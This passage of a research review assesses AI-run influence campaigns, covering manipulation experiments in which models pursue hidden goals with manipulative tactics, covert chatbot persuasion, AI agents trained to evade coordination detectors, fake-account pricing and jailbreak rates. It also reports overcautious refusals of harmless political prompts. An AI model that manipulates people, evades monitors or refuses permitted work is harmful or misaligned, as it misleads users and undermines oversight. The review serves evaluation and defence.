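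Persuasiveness also varies by model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, studied attempts to get around a person's ability to reason, for example by inventing urgency or playing on guilt, rather than persuasion by argument, which is legal and often welcome. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments on public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

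The researchers divided participants into three groups of about equal size. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked to a model that had the same kind of hidden goal but was told not to deceive and was given no instructions to manipulate. The third read cards that argued for one side. Afterwards, participants stated their opinion again and chose whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

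| Outcome | Public policy | Investments | Health supplements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing opinion grew stronger | Both models beat the cards | Both models beat the cards, and the manipulative one did best | The model without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards |
| Opinion switched sides | Both models beat the cards | Both models beat the cards | Only the manipulative model beat the cards |
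| Agreed to a step such as signing a petition or seeing an adviser | Both models beat the cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Committed money | No clear difference | Both models beat the cards | No clear difference |

The cards were persuasive too, so the study measures how much the AI adds to ordinary one-sided material, and "no clear difference" does not mean that the model had no effect. This comparison comes closer to measuring uplift than the one with a nonpolitical chat, because an operator without a model would still have propaganda to post.

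In the policy conversations, the model with manipulative instructions used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other model, but the two changed people's opinions on policy about equally often. This is the most useful result for evaluators, because a propensity test that only counted manipulative replies would have rated the first model more than three times as dangerous.

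People changed their beliefs less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it disparaged another group or raised doubts about the person's surroundings. These are only correlations. A model might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting, in which case the appeal did not cause the failure.

Results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two. But Akbulut and colleagues combined the experimental conditions for that comparison, so it shows that people in India responded differently overall but does not establish that the AI's advantage differed there.

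### How the study feeds Google's threshold

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* defines "critical capability levels" as levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protections. The manipulation level covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behavior "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still lists harmful manipulation among the risks of misuse.

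*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) calls the level exploratory and describes the human experiments as the foundation for testing Google's models against this risk. The published results are for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, and newer models may do better.

It is hard to tell from these results whether a model has crossed the threshold. The experiments can show that a model beats a set of cards, but not that it would cause severe harm, because no ethics board would approve a study that caused such harm. Participants risked a few pounds or dollars at most. Someone therefore has to decide, ideally before seeing the results, how large an advantage in a low-stakes experiment would be alarming when the stakes are high.

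The threshold also covers only direct interactions between a person and an AI, and Akbulut and colleagues say they did not assess AI as a tool for producing an influence campaign's content. Google's test has a human audience but no campaign, and Anthropic's campaign test has no human audience.

### When nobody has to listen

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion under more natural conditions. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second group used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

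Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about 11 times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The ratio of 11 to 1 is a safer summary than 21 to 1, because rounding a figure as small as 1 point can greatly change the ratio.

Timing may explain part of the gap. The open conversation came after the eight weeks, so its effect probably had little time to fade, and the conversations with debaters and canvassers show how much fading to expect. The covert chatbot could also argue only when the user brought up the subject, so someone who mostly asked for recipes and help with email may have seen very few of its arguments. The operator of a persona in an influence campaign can raise the subject at any time, although people can ignore the persona.

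Even so, this is the best evidence available on covert persuasion over weeks, and it suggests that experiments with a captive audience greatly overstate what a campaign could do. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most research on AI persuasion relies on "enforced exposure", meaning that researchers pay people for their attention. An operator has to get the attention of strangers who are looking at something else.

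Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate two steps that paid experiments run together: a person has to receive a message before they can accept it. In simple terms,

average effect = share of people who pay attention × average effect on those people

Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI. If a conversation moved each of those 73 by 10 points, the average across all 8,000 would be about 0.09 points. A model twice as persuasive would raise the average to about 0.18 points, while getting 800 people to talk to the original model would raise it to 1 point.

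Most campaigns post short messages instead of holding long conversations, but the format may matter less than one would expect. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes a British study with more than 42,000 participants in which conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than single written messages, so the messages had about two-thirds of the effect. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that conversations or messages tailored to the reader were much more persuasive than one generic message. Participants in both studies had agreed to take part and were shown the messages directly, whereas a message on a social media feed competes with other content.

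The cost of getting people's attention also reduces how much AI saves. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. A saving of 25% to 52% would matter to a campaign manager, but it is modest given that AI makes the writing itself almost free. These figures are for open political campaigning, and a covert operator would have different costs, such as replacing banned accounts.

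A campaign also needs the people it persuades to pass the message on. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. Both AIs changed beliefs substantially. But when participants wrote mock social media posts afterwards, the AI that promoted the theory had little effect on what they wrote, while the one that debunked it had a large effect. People who come to half-believe a rumor may be unwilling to endorse it publicly. If that holds outside the laboratory, a campaign could persuade some readers and still fail to spread.

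Labeling messages as AI-generated is unlikely to make them much less persuasive. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which policy messages moved opinions by almost 10 points, whether the label credited an AI or a human expert. Most participants believed the labels. However, learning that a supposed neighbor is a fake account run from abroad might discredit a message more than learning that an AI wrote it.

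Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that strong results in studies have not led to persuasion in the real world. The documented campaigns fit that view, but small effects are very hard to detect outside an experiment. The main study of Russian posts in 2016 could generally rule out only effects about six times as large as the covert chatbot's, so it would almost certainly have missed a real campaign as effective as the chatbot.

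### Many accounts and a false consensus

Nearly all of these experiments involve one persuader at a time, whereas a campaign has hundreds of accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) argues that the number of accounts could itself be persuasive. It defines a swarm as a group of AI agents that, with little human oversight, keep stable identities, work toward a common goal in varied language, and adapt to how people respond.

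Such agents could post the same opinion in many separate communities and like one another's posts. Readers would then see apparently independent people, some from the other political side, agreeing with one another. Schroeder and colleagues call this a synthetic consensus. They expect people to adjust their opinions to match it because people often follow what their peers seem to think more than evidence.

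If they are right, the experiments above could understate the danger. A model that talks to one person persuades mainly by supplying many facts, which the person has to read. A consensus requires much less attention from the reader. Someone who scrolls past forty short comments without reading their arguments may still come away thinking everybody agrees.

The article presents these harms as "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms are designed and what they reward, and it does not estimate the size of the effect. Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s give good reason to think the basic mechanism is real. People judged the length of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer, and they went along with the actors about a third of the time. Conformity fell sharply when even one actor gave the right answer. Genuine users on a social network voice plenty of dissent,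 so it would be much harder for a campaign to present a reader with unanimous agreement than it was for Asch.

Tianqi Song and colleagues tested something closer to the claim in 2024 by having people discuss social issues with either one AI agent or several, while keeping the content the same. People who faced several agents felt more social pressure and moved further toward the agents' position. This supports the idea that the number of agents matters in addition to their arguments. However, the participants had agreed to join the conversation, which again guarantees attention. Even the field experiment in which researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on Reddit measured whether individual comments changed minds, not whether a crowd of accounts did.

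A proper test would use a realistic feed and show every participant the same arguments. Some participants would see all of them posted by one account, and others would see them spread across five or twenty accounts. Some feeds would also include genuine users who disagree. The researchers would ask participants what their opinion is, how many people they think share it, and whether they would express it publicly. Participants' willingness to speak could change even if their opinion did not. Spamouflage's harassment of dissidents shows that some operators would count making people less willing to speak as a success, since they care more about silencing critics than persuading them.

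## Tests of platform defenses

A campaign needs many accounts to create a false consensus, and those accounts must stay online long enough for people to see them. Platforms can stop fake accounts when they sign up, log in or post, or after someone reports them. AI developers can also ban operators who misuse their models.

| Defense | What defenders examine | What AI-written text changes |
|---|---|---|
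| Sign-up checks | Phone numbers, email addresses, puzzles meant to stop software | Nothing |
| Device and network signals | Logins, devices and internet connections, which only the platform sees | Nothing |
| Behavioral detection | Copied text, shared links, timing, posts with similar meanings | Defeats checks for exact copies, but affects the others much less |
| Human investigation | Whole networks, their history and tips from other companies | Removes some clues, such as repeated spelling mistakes |
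| User reports | Whatever looks suspicious to an ordinary person | Probably makes fake accounts harder to notice |
| Bans by AI developers | Prompts and account records | Makes this defense possible, unless the operator runs an open-weight model |

### Sign-up checks and the price of an account

Many platforms ask a new user to enter a code sent by text message. Vendors sell access to phone numbers that can receive these codes, and the price roughly measures what the check costs an operator. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced an index of daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

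Prices vary widely by country. Over the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID. The price therefore depends only partly on a platform's own checks.

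A purchased verification can also fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number, since many platforms now block some types. If the buyer pays the average US price for every attempt, including failures, 1,000 verified accounts would cost about $1,240 at the lower success rate and $290 at the higher one. Even the larger sum is close to what the Internet Research Agency paid one English-language employee for a month.

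The index may also give some warning of campaigns. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, where users can see the country code of an account's phone number. The researchers found no such link for platforms like Facebook, where an operator can use an account registered in another country. Campaigns are a plausible cause of the increase, but the vendors also sell to scammers, and the price data don't identify the buyers.

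The most extensive field test of platform defenses comes from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the test's sixth round, which ran on seven platforms from September to November 2025. The team first tried to create accounts with software. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the accounts immediately. TikTok and YouTube did little to block the software, while X and Instagram put up more obstacles but did not stop it. The team could not automate sign-up on VKontakte, a Russian network that accepts registrations only through its mobile app.

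Ready-made accounts cost about 1 euro cent each for Instagram and X, 7 cents for TikTok and 72 cents for VKontakte. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues treat a high price as a sign of strong defenses, but their results only partly support this. X later removed 82% of the fake accounts in the experiment, while TikTok removed 4%, even though TikTok accounts cost several times as much. Sellers may charge less for accounts they expect to disappear soon.

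Sign-up checks raise the cost of a campaign but do not prevent it. A human operator and an AI agent pay the same price to pass them, so better models weaken this defense only if they can find cheaper or more reliable vendors.

### Device and network signals

A platform can see whether a hundred accounts log in from one device, even if the accounts post in different styles. Outsiders can see only that an account has disappeared, so they rarely know whether a signal like this was the reason.

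In *Social Media Bot Policies*, Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues (2024) at the University of Notre Dame tested this defense on eight platforms. They created accounts by hand, then had software log in and publish a harmless post from each. OpenAI's models supplied the content, which on most platforms was the word "test". The researchers checked the posts twice a week from June 10 to July 31, 2024.

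Facebook and Instagram each suspended three accounts before a fourth succeeded. The researchers suspected that the pattern of logins, and perhaps the empty profiles, had triggered the suspensions. The wording of the posts is very unlikely to have been the cause. The other platforms took no action against the accounts or posts, except for Threads, where access depended on the suspended Instagram accounts.

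Radivojevic and colleagues conclude that all eight platforms failed to detect their bots, which is harsh on some of them. The Reddit bot posted in a private forum and broke no rule. None of the bots replied to anyone, promoted anything or worked with another account, so there was little harm to detect. The test, now more than two years old, shows that one quiet automated account could survive for several weeks in 2024. But device and network signals are most useful for linking many accounts to one operator, which the researchers did not test.

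The best sign that these checks can hinder an AI campaign is that IntelEye, the Israeli firm, could use only about a tenth of the accounts it bought for its agents. The firm did not say why the rest failed, and some may not have worked when it bought them. Platforms could settle the question by publishing how many fake accounts they link through devices and connections alone, without revealing their methods.

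### Buying fake engagement

In the main part of the NATO experiment, the team published 126 nonpolitical posts from 28 fake accounts and paid commercial vendors to make the posts look popular. For about €250, the vendors delivered roughly 99,000 likes, comments, shares and views. The team identified 30,011 accounts that produced this engagement and tracked what happened to them.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks |
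|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

The report is inconsistent about two of these figures. It gives both percentages for TikTok in different places. Its summary says that X removed about half of the fake accounts, while the main text gives 82%. Only the 82% fits the reported average of 50.4% across the seven platforms.

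That average is a large improvement on 13% in 2024 and 14% in 2022. Vendors also delivered more slowly, with about 76.5% of the engagement arriving within three days, down from 96% a year earlier. But removing an account does not necessarily remove its engagement. VKontakte deleted almost every fake account but left most of the fake engagement in place, so the posts still looked popular.

Vendors' bots are more like the crude "amplifiers" in the Iranian network that Meta removed than its carefully invented "creators". The 28 accounts that published the posts are closer to creators, and they lasted longer. After two months, Bluesky had removed all four of the accounts on its platform and X had removed two of four. The team lists no comparable removals on the other five platforms. The sample is very small, but it suggests a platform can get much better at countering bulk amplifiers while still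 missing the accounts they promote.

The team also had AI tools write, illustrate and publish posts on every platform without human intervention. This shows that automated publishing works, though the posts did not have to persuade anyone. Fake engagement reached AI-generated posts faster than human-made ones on X and Instagram, but more slowly on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte. The team interprets slower delivery as a sign of better detection, but the vendors' bots delivered the engagement in both cases, and their schedules may have differed for other reasons.

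The platforms ranked differently on advertising. The team used fake accounts to spend €130 on advertisements, which received 206,234 views but only 200 likes. It then ordered fake comments on them. Instagram let through more than three times the number ordered, X about 25%, YouTube 21%, Facebook less than 1% and TikTok none. TikTok, which was the worst at removing fake accounts, had the best result on advertisements. Results from one platform, or for one kind of abuse, therefore do not represent platform defenses as a whole.

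### Detectors tested on AI-written campaigns

The accounts in the NATO experiment sold engagement to anyone who paid. To test whether coordination detectors can find an AI-written campaign, researchers need to know exactly which accounts belong to it.

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) inserted invented campaigns into real data from Telegram, a messaging app on which channels broadcast to subscribers. The data contained 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels, many of them about the wars in Gaza and Iran. Each campaign added 5, 10 or 20 channels. A language model wrote the posts for each added channel in the voice of a real one. Every day, each added channel published ten ordinary posts and either one or four that pushed a fictional story.

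A detector that looked for identical text identified copied campaigns perfectly, but did no better than guessing when each channel used its own wording. A detector that compared meaning ranked the channels of every busy campaign as more suspicious than nearly all genuine channels, even when half the campaign's channels wrote in Russian and half in English. Quiet campaigns, with one story post per channel per day, were much harder to distinguish from genuine channels. At most one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

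Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied accounts that learn from being caught in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*. They built simulated agents from the records of 12 Twitter campaigns. A trained policy, much simpler than a modern AI agent, chose the emotion, type and timing of each post, and a language model wrote the words. The researchers then trained the agents and detectors against each other in turn. They compared a detector trained on the resulting agents with one trained only on the old campaigns.

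| What the detector had to find | Detector | Campaign accounts found | Genuine accounts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy AI-written Telegram campaigns | Compares meaning | 80% | At most 0.3% |
| A quiet AI-written Telegram campaign | Compares meaning | 80% | 16.6% |
| Simulated agents that adapt | Trained on old campaigns | 57% | 12% |
| Simulated agents that adapt | Trained on adaptive agents | 85% | 10% |
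| Real accounts of Russian military intelligence | Trained on old campaigns | 42% | 10% |
| Real accounts of Russian military intelligence | Trained on adaptive agents | 73% | 10% |

The last two rows cover archived accounts that were not run by AI, but they show that training a detector against simulated opponents can help it detect a real campaign that was not in its training data.

A false positive rate of 10% is far too high for automatic bans. On the platform imagined earlier, with 1,000 fake accounts among a million, a detector with the fourth row's results would catch 850 fakes and wrongly flag 99,900 genuine users. Fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would be fake. The detector could still help investigators choose accounts to examine, if they had other evidence to narrow the list.

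The 0.3% false positive rate is much better, but less precise than it looks. With at most 195 genuine channels, one wrongly flagged channel is about 0.5%, so a lower figure is possible only as an average over several versions of a campaign. The true rate on a large platform could easily be several times higher or lower. At the 16.6% rate for the quiet campaign, finding eight of its ten channels meant wrongly flagging about 32 genuine ones.

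The detector wrongly flagged 30% of channels devoted to alternative views of geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some groups were small, with only eight Israeli channels, so the exact rates mean little. A simple explanation for the pattern is that outlets that repeat the same sources look coordinated. A platform that tuned its detector to catch quiet campaigns could therefore silence particular political communities.

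Text alone was a poor basis for detecting campaigns even before operators had good language models. Tian and Rizoiu measured accuracy with a score on which guessing gets about 0.5 and the maximum is 1. A text-only detector scored 0.88 on campaigns from actors it had trained on and 0.52 on unfamiliar ones. IOHunter, an existing detector that combines text with the network of ties between accounts, fell only from 0.92 to 0.79. The new detector scored 0.81 on unfamiliar actors, too close to IOHunter's score to call it better. Its advantage was much clearer against the adaptive agents, but those resembled the agents it had trained on.

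When the researchers froze the new detector and trained fresh agents to evade it, it still missed only 18% to 23% of them. Agents rewarded only for engagement became easier to catch because they picked up habits that had exposed earlier campaigns. This supports the idea that an operator has to give up some reach to avoid detection. The trade-off was not strict, however, since agents that had learned to attract engagement before the contest kept much of that advantage after they learned to hide. The researchers also used a model to predict engagement rather than measuring it with real readers.

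Schroeder and colleagues expect varied AI accounts to escape detectors that look for suspicious similarity, and they propose testing detectors against simulated swarms. Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran a similar test, in which they replaced the real Telegram channels with simulated ones, all generated by the same language model, and added the same kinds of campaign. Every detector failed. The meaning-based detector had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 ordinary channels to find 80% of the campaign's channels.

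The simulated channels all reacted to the same news in the same style. This made them about 40 times as similar to one another as real channels are, so the whole population looked like a campaign. The campaigns themselves had not become more skillful, which weakens any claim that a model "evaded detection" on a platform where language models play the users. An evaluator could avoid the problem by placing the model's posts among real ones, as the first half of the Telegram study did.

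Neither study tested language-model agents that made their own decisions on a live platform, so the evidence is limited. It suggests that detectors that use meaning and behavior can find busy AI-written campaigns, but can find quiet ones only with a rate of false accusations that few platforms would accept.

### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI-written accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview without telling its users, who post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Over about four months, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 "deltas", which users award to comments that change their view, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

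Researchers who secretly tested AI persuasion on Reddit users created 34 accounts, and Reddit's automated spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of them (62%), according to a 404 Media article that Administrata reposted as *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. A shadowban hides an account's posts from others without telling its owner. The other 13 accounts were still active when the researchers told the forum's moderators about the study. Reddit then banned them all, and its chief legal officer said that neither the company nor the moderators had known about the experiment in advance, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*.

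Reddit's filters were therefore fairly good at catching single accounts, but nobody at Reddit seems to have recognized that the accounts were connected. It would help to know when each ban came, because the 62% counts early and late bans equally. Removing an account on its first day prevents nearly everything it might do, but removing it in the fourth month prevents very little. The researchers also read every comment before it was posted, so the test provides little evidence of how long accounts would last if an AI agent ran them alone.

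The moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated people who never agreed to take part. Their post, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists invented identities including a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers had also used a model to infer users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, and tailored arguments accordingly. According to the moderators, the researchers adopted this personalized approach without returning to the university's ethics commission, which had approved a different one.

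The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They also said that telling users would have made the study impossible. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but judged the risks minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", in a post quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers then decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

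The moderators have the stronger argument. Someone who asks strangers to challenge their opinion has not agreed to hear a made-up account of abuse, and the researchers could not know who was reading. The researchers could have learned much of what they did about Reddit's defenses without such stories. The Notre Dame team learned something about suspensions by posting the word "test", and the NATO team bought engagement only for its own nonpolitical posts. However, harmless tests cannot show whether users would notice and report a persuasive fake.

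### User reports and human investigation

The NATO team reported a sample of the fake accounts five weeks after buying the engagement. Five days later, Facebook had removed nearly a quarter of those reported to it, the highest share of any platform. X had removed 2.5% and VKontakte 2%. Platforms did worse in 2019, when over 95% of reported accounts were still active after three weeks, according to NATO StratCom COE's *How social media companies are failing to combat inauthentic behaviour online*.

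User reports are the weakest of the defenses for which there is direct evidence. The low figures for X and VKontakte overstate the weakness, because those platforms had already removed most of the fake accounts, and the ones left to report were those their systems had found hardest to catch. Still, reports from a user who knew the accounts were fake usually had no effect within five days. Ordinary users don't have that certainty, and convincing AI text gives them less reason to be suspicious.

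Trained investigators do better once they know where to look. When the NATO team gave TikTok a sample of its posts, TikTok removed the fake activity on those posts but left it on posts the team had not shared. Meta found its side of the "International Burke Institute" network after a tip from OpenAI. Both platforms relied on outside information, so these cases show that people can trace and remove a campaign once alerted, but not what share of campaigns they find.

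Commercial investigators sometimes supply such tips. Cyabra, a company that sells detection services, analyzed posts for the NATO report about the Russian drones that entered Polish airspace in September 2025. It judged 22% of 3,622 profiles to be fake and described a newer type that comments under popular posts by real people instead of boosting other fakes, which would leave fewer ties between a campaign's accounts. The analysis gives no false positive rate, so it is hard to say how many of the roughly 800 profiles labeled fake belonged to people who sincerely distrusted the Polish government.

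### Bans by AI developers

An AI developer can refuse an operator's requests or close the account. In *Beyond Spam Bots*, Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026) measured how often eight models produced prohibited text when testers used various tricks to get it. For misinformation, the rate ranged from 5.75% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 74.25% for the open-weight DeepSeek-R1, with GPT-5 at 17%. An open-weight model with its safeguards removed reached 80%.

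Newer models have replaced most of these, but the comparison between the last two is still useful. DeepSeek-R1 produced misinformation almost as readily with its safeguards as the other model did without any. Safeguards made more difference for other harmful content, such as help with crimes, where the rates were 30.5% with them and 74.5% without. The two systems may differ in other ways, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the effect of removing safeguards. The test also measured only how readily the models write prohibited text.

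*Beyond Spam Bots* also describes a seven-day campaign in which AI agents spread false claims about heart medication, reached over 85,000 people and led 347 real users to repeat the claims. It concludes that platforms' detection systems failed. However, it doesn't explain how it obtained these numbers or counted the real users, and it doesn't say which accounts survived. If the campaign had been real, it would have frightened members of a health anxiety forum about their medicine, a much more serious breach than the one in Zurich. The campaign is more likely an illustration and should not be treated as a test of platform defenses.

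The A2Z campaign provides better evidence on bans. OpenAI's ban silenced it for weeks, until some accounts resumed posting, apparently with another company's model. A ban can therefore interrupt a campaign and reveal it to investigators. Bans work best when developers share what they find, and they do not affect operators who run open-weight models.

### What outsiders can still see

People outside a platform depend on what it chooses to publish or has to disclose. In late 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues rated TikTok the most open of the seven platforms because it published details of covert campaigns as well as totals, and was the only one to discuss the results with them. X's latest report covered 2024. Meta published how many fake accounts it removed from Facebook but not from Instagram, and YouTube and Bluesky gave partial figures.

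Meta's 2026 threat reports fill part of that gap by giving the number of Instagram accounts in each network they describe. But nobody has replaced Twitter's public archive of the posts themselves.

European law may restore some access. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to the EU, and the detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. In principle, their requests could cover the device and network signals that outsiders can't examine now.

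The US government has cut back its teams that counter foreign influence campaigns. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had passed warnings to platforms, and in April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. US intelligence agencies retain some capacity, since they helped trace the agents built on Chinese open-weight models in 2026.

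Payment records provide evidence that does not depend on the platforms. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit followed the NATO team's ten cryptocurrency payments to vendors and could reliably trace four to the vendor's own account. One vendor, apparently based in Russia, had received about $265,000 in 681 payments since September 2023. Its income fell sharply after 2024, a year of many elections. The timing suggests political customers, but the records do not show what the customers bought.

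Schroeder and colleagues argue that platforms have a reason not to search thoroughly for fake accounts, because these accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money. They call for continuous monitoring with public audits. The audits would need to cover more than the number of accounts removed, which can rise because a platform's defenses improved or because operators created more fakes. An auditor could distinguish between the two by planting a known set of harmless test accounts, as the NATO team did.

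## What the cases imply for the design of an evaluation

The agents that state-backed groups and private firms built on Chinese open-weight models came closest to a full trial of an AI operator. They worked on real platforms, among people who had not agreed to take part. But most of what is public about their performance comes from the co-founder of one of the firms that ran them. Every other case lacks at least one of three things: an AI that makes most of the decisions, the defenses of a real platform, or an audience free to ignore the campaign.

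| Case | Who acted | What investigators or researchers measured | Resistance | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency | Hundreds of paid staff | Output, reach and, on Twitter, effect | Little before the 2016 election | Effect on Facebook users and on news coverage |
| Spamouflage | Staff linked to Chinese police | Output and reach | Repeated takedowns | Fear among the people it harassed |
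| Nine campaigns that used Claude | People who gave Claude part of the work | Output and some reach | Claude's refusals and Anthropic's bans | What the operators could have done with another tool |
| Anthropic's simulated campaigns | A helpful-only model | Output, and reach among simulated users | Simulated bans and posting limits | Human readers |
| *IO Factory* | An open-weight model in every role | Simulated reach and effect | None, because the platform had no moderation | Takedowns and human readers |
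| Conversations compared with debaters and canvassers | One AI | Effect on opinions and donations | None beyond the listener's own doubts | The work of getting anyone's attention |
| Covert chatbot used for eight weeks | One AI | Effect on opinions | Users who were busy with other things | Personas, platforms and large numbers of accounts |
| NATO's purchases of fake engagement | Vendors' bots | Output, and how long it stayed online | Seven real platforms | Persuasion |
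| AI-written Telegram campaigns | A language model writing for invented channels | Detection | Detectors that could not ban anyone | An operator that reacts |
| Undisclosed comments on Reddit | Researchers who approved each AI comment | Effect on some users, and bans | Reddit's spam filters | Consent, and an AI working alone |

The contrast between the open conversations and the covert chatbot shows how much an attentive audience can inflate a model's measured capability. Weak defenses can also inflate it, so the amount of resistance in the test deserves as much thought as the scoring.

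A single total can also hide which parts of the work a model still cannot do. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* reports that the first version of Anthropic's test had 70 success criteria per scenario, but a platform can do little with the share that a model met. Anthropic's written judgment of Mythos Preview, which outside evaluators supported, was more useful. Anthropic concluded that the model could not yet manage personas and networks effectively, coordinate the delivery of posts, or manipulate people into helping on a large scale. These abilities are worth scoring separately because a platform could prepare for improvement in any of them.

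### Where refusal and text-quality tests fit

Many tests prompt a model for a piece of text and record whether it complies. DisElect, an early example, contains 2,200 malicious and 50 harmless prompts about British politics. Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024) ran it on 13 models in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The prompts covered four stages of a small campaign: a false news article, the fake accounts to spread it, their posts, and replies to those posts. Most models broadly complied. The few that refused also refused harmless election prompts, so their refusals were not specific to disinformation.

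Williams and colleagues also ran experiments with 2,340 people to see whether the text could pass as human. For almost all the models released since 2022, people failed more than half the time to recognize the text as machine-written, and two models passed as human more often than human writers did. This kind of test was therefore close to saturation in 2024. It can still screen out models that write badly, but it can't distinguish between those that write well.

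*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) measures models' willingness using new material every week. Its software collects about a million items a week from outlets and official accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran, and extracts claims that would do harm if many people believed them. It drops claims that a fact-checking model rates as true and samples 50 of the rest. Each tested model receives four requests per claim, ranging from a plain request for a social media post to one that casts the model as a news influencer. None mentions where the claim came from or whether it is false.

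A model's integrity score is the share of its responses that neither repeat the claim at full strength nor make it worse. The 17 models scored between 9.3% and 91.0%. Quelle and colleagues also gave the models 50 harmless political claims and 50 accurate claims critical of China to find out why some models refused. The table shows how often seven of the models complied.

| Model | Claims from state campaigns | Harmless political claims | Accurate claims critical of China |
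|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78% | 97% | 97% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 98% |

Haiku 4.5 has the best integrity score partly because it responds cautiously to all political posts. It often added advice about journalism ethics to harmless posts, which the grader counted as weakening the claim. Compliance rates also don't show differences in what the models wrote. GPT-5.6 Sol always produced a post but never made a claim more harmful, and it toned the claim down in about a third of its responses. The three Ministral models made claims more harmful in more than 60% of their responses, usually by inventing details.

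Quelle and colleagues suggest that censorship improves the scores of some Chinese models. This is plausible for Kimi K3, whose developer blocked 55 of 200 China-critical requests before they reached the model. But state media in Russia, China and Iran presumably publish few claims that criticize China, so a filter for such criticism would block little of the benchmark's material. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused most of the China-critical requests but complied with two-thirds of those based on claims from state campaigns.

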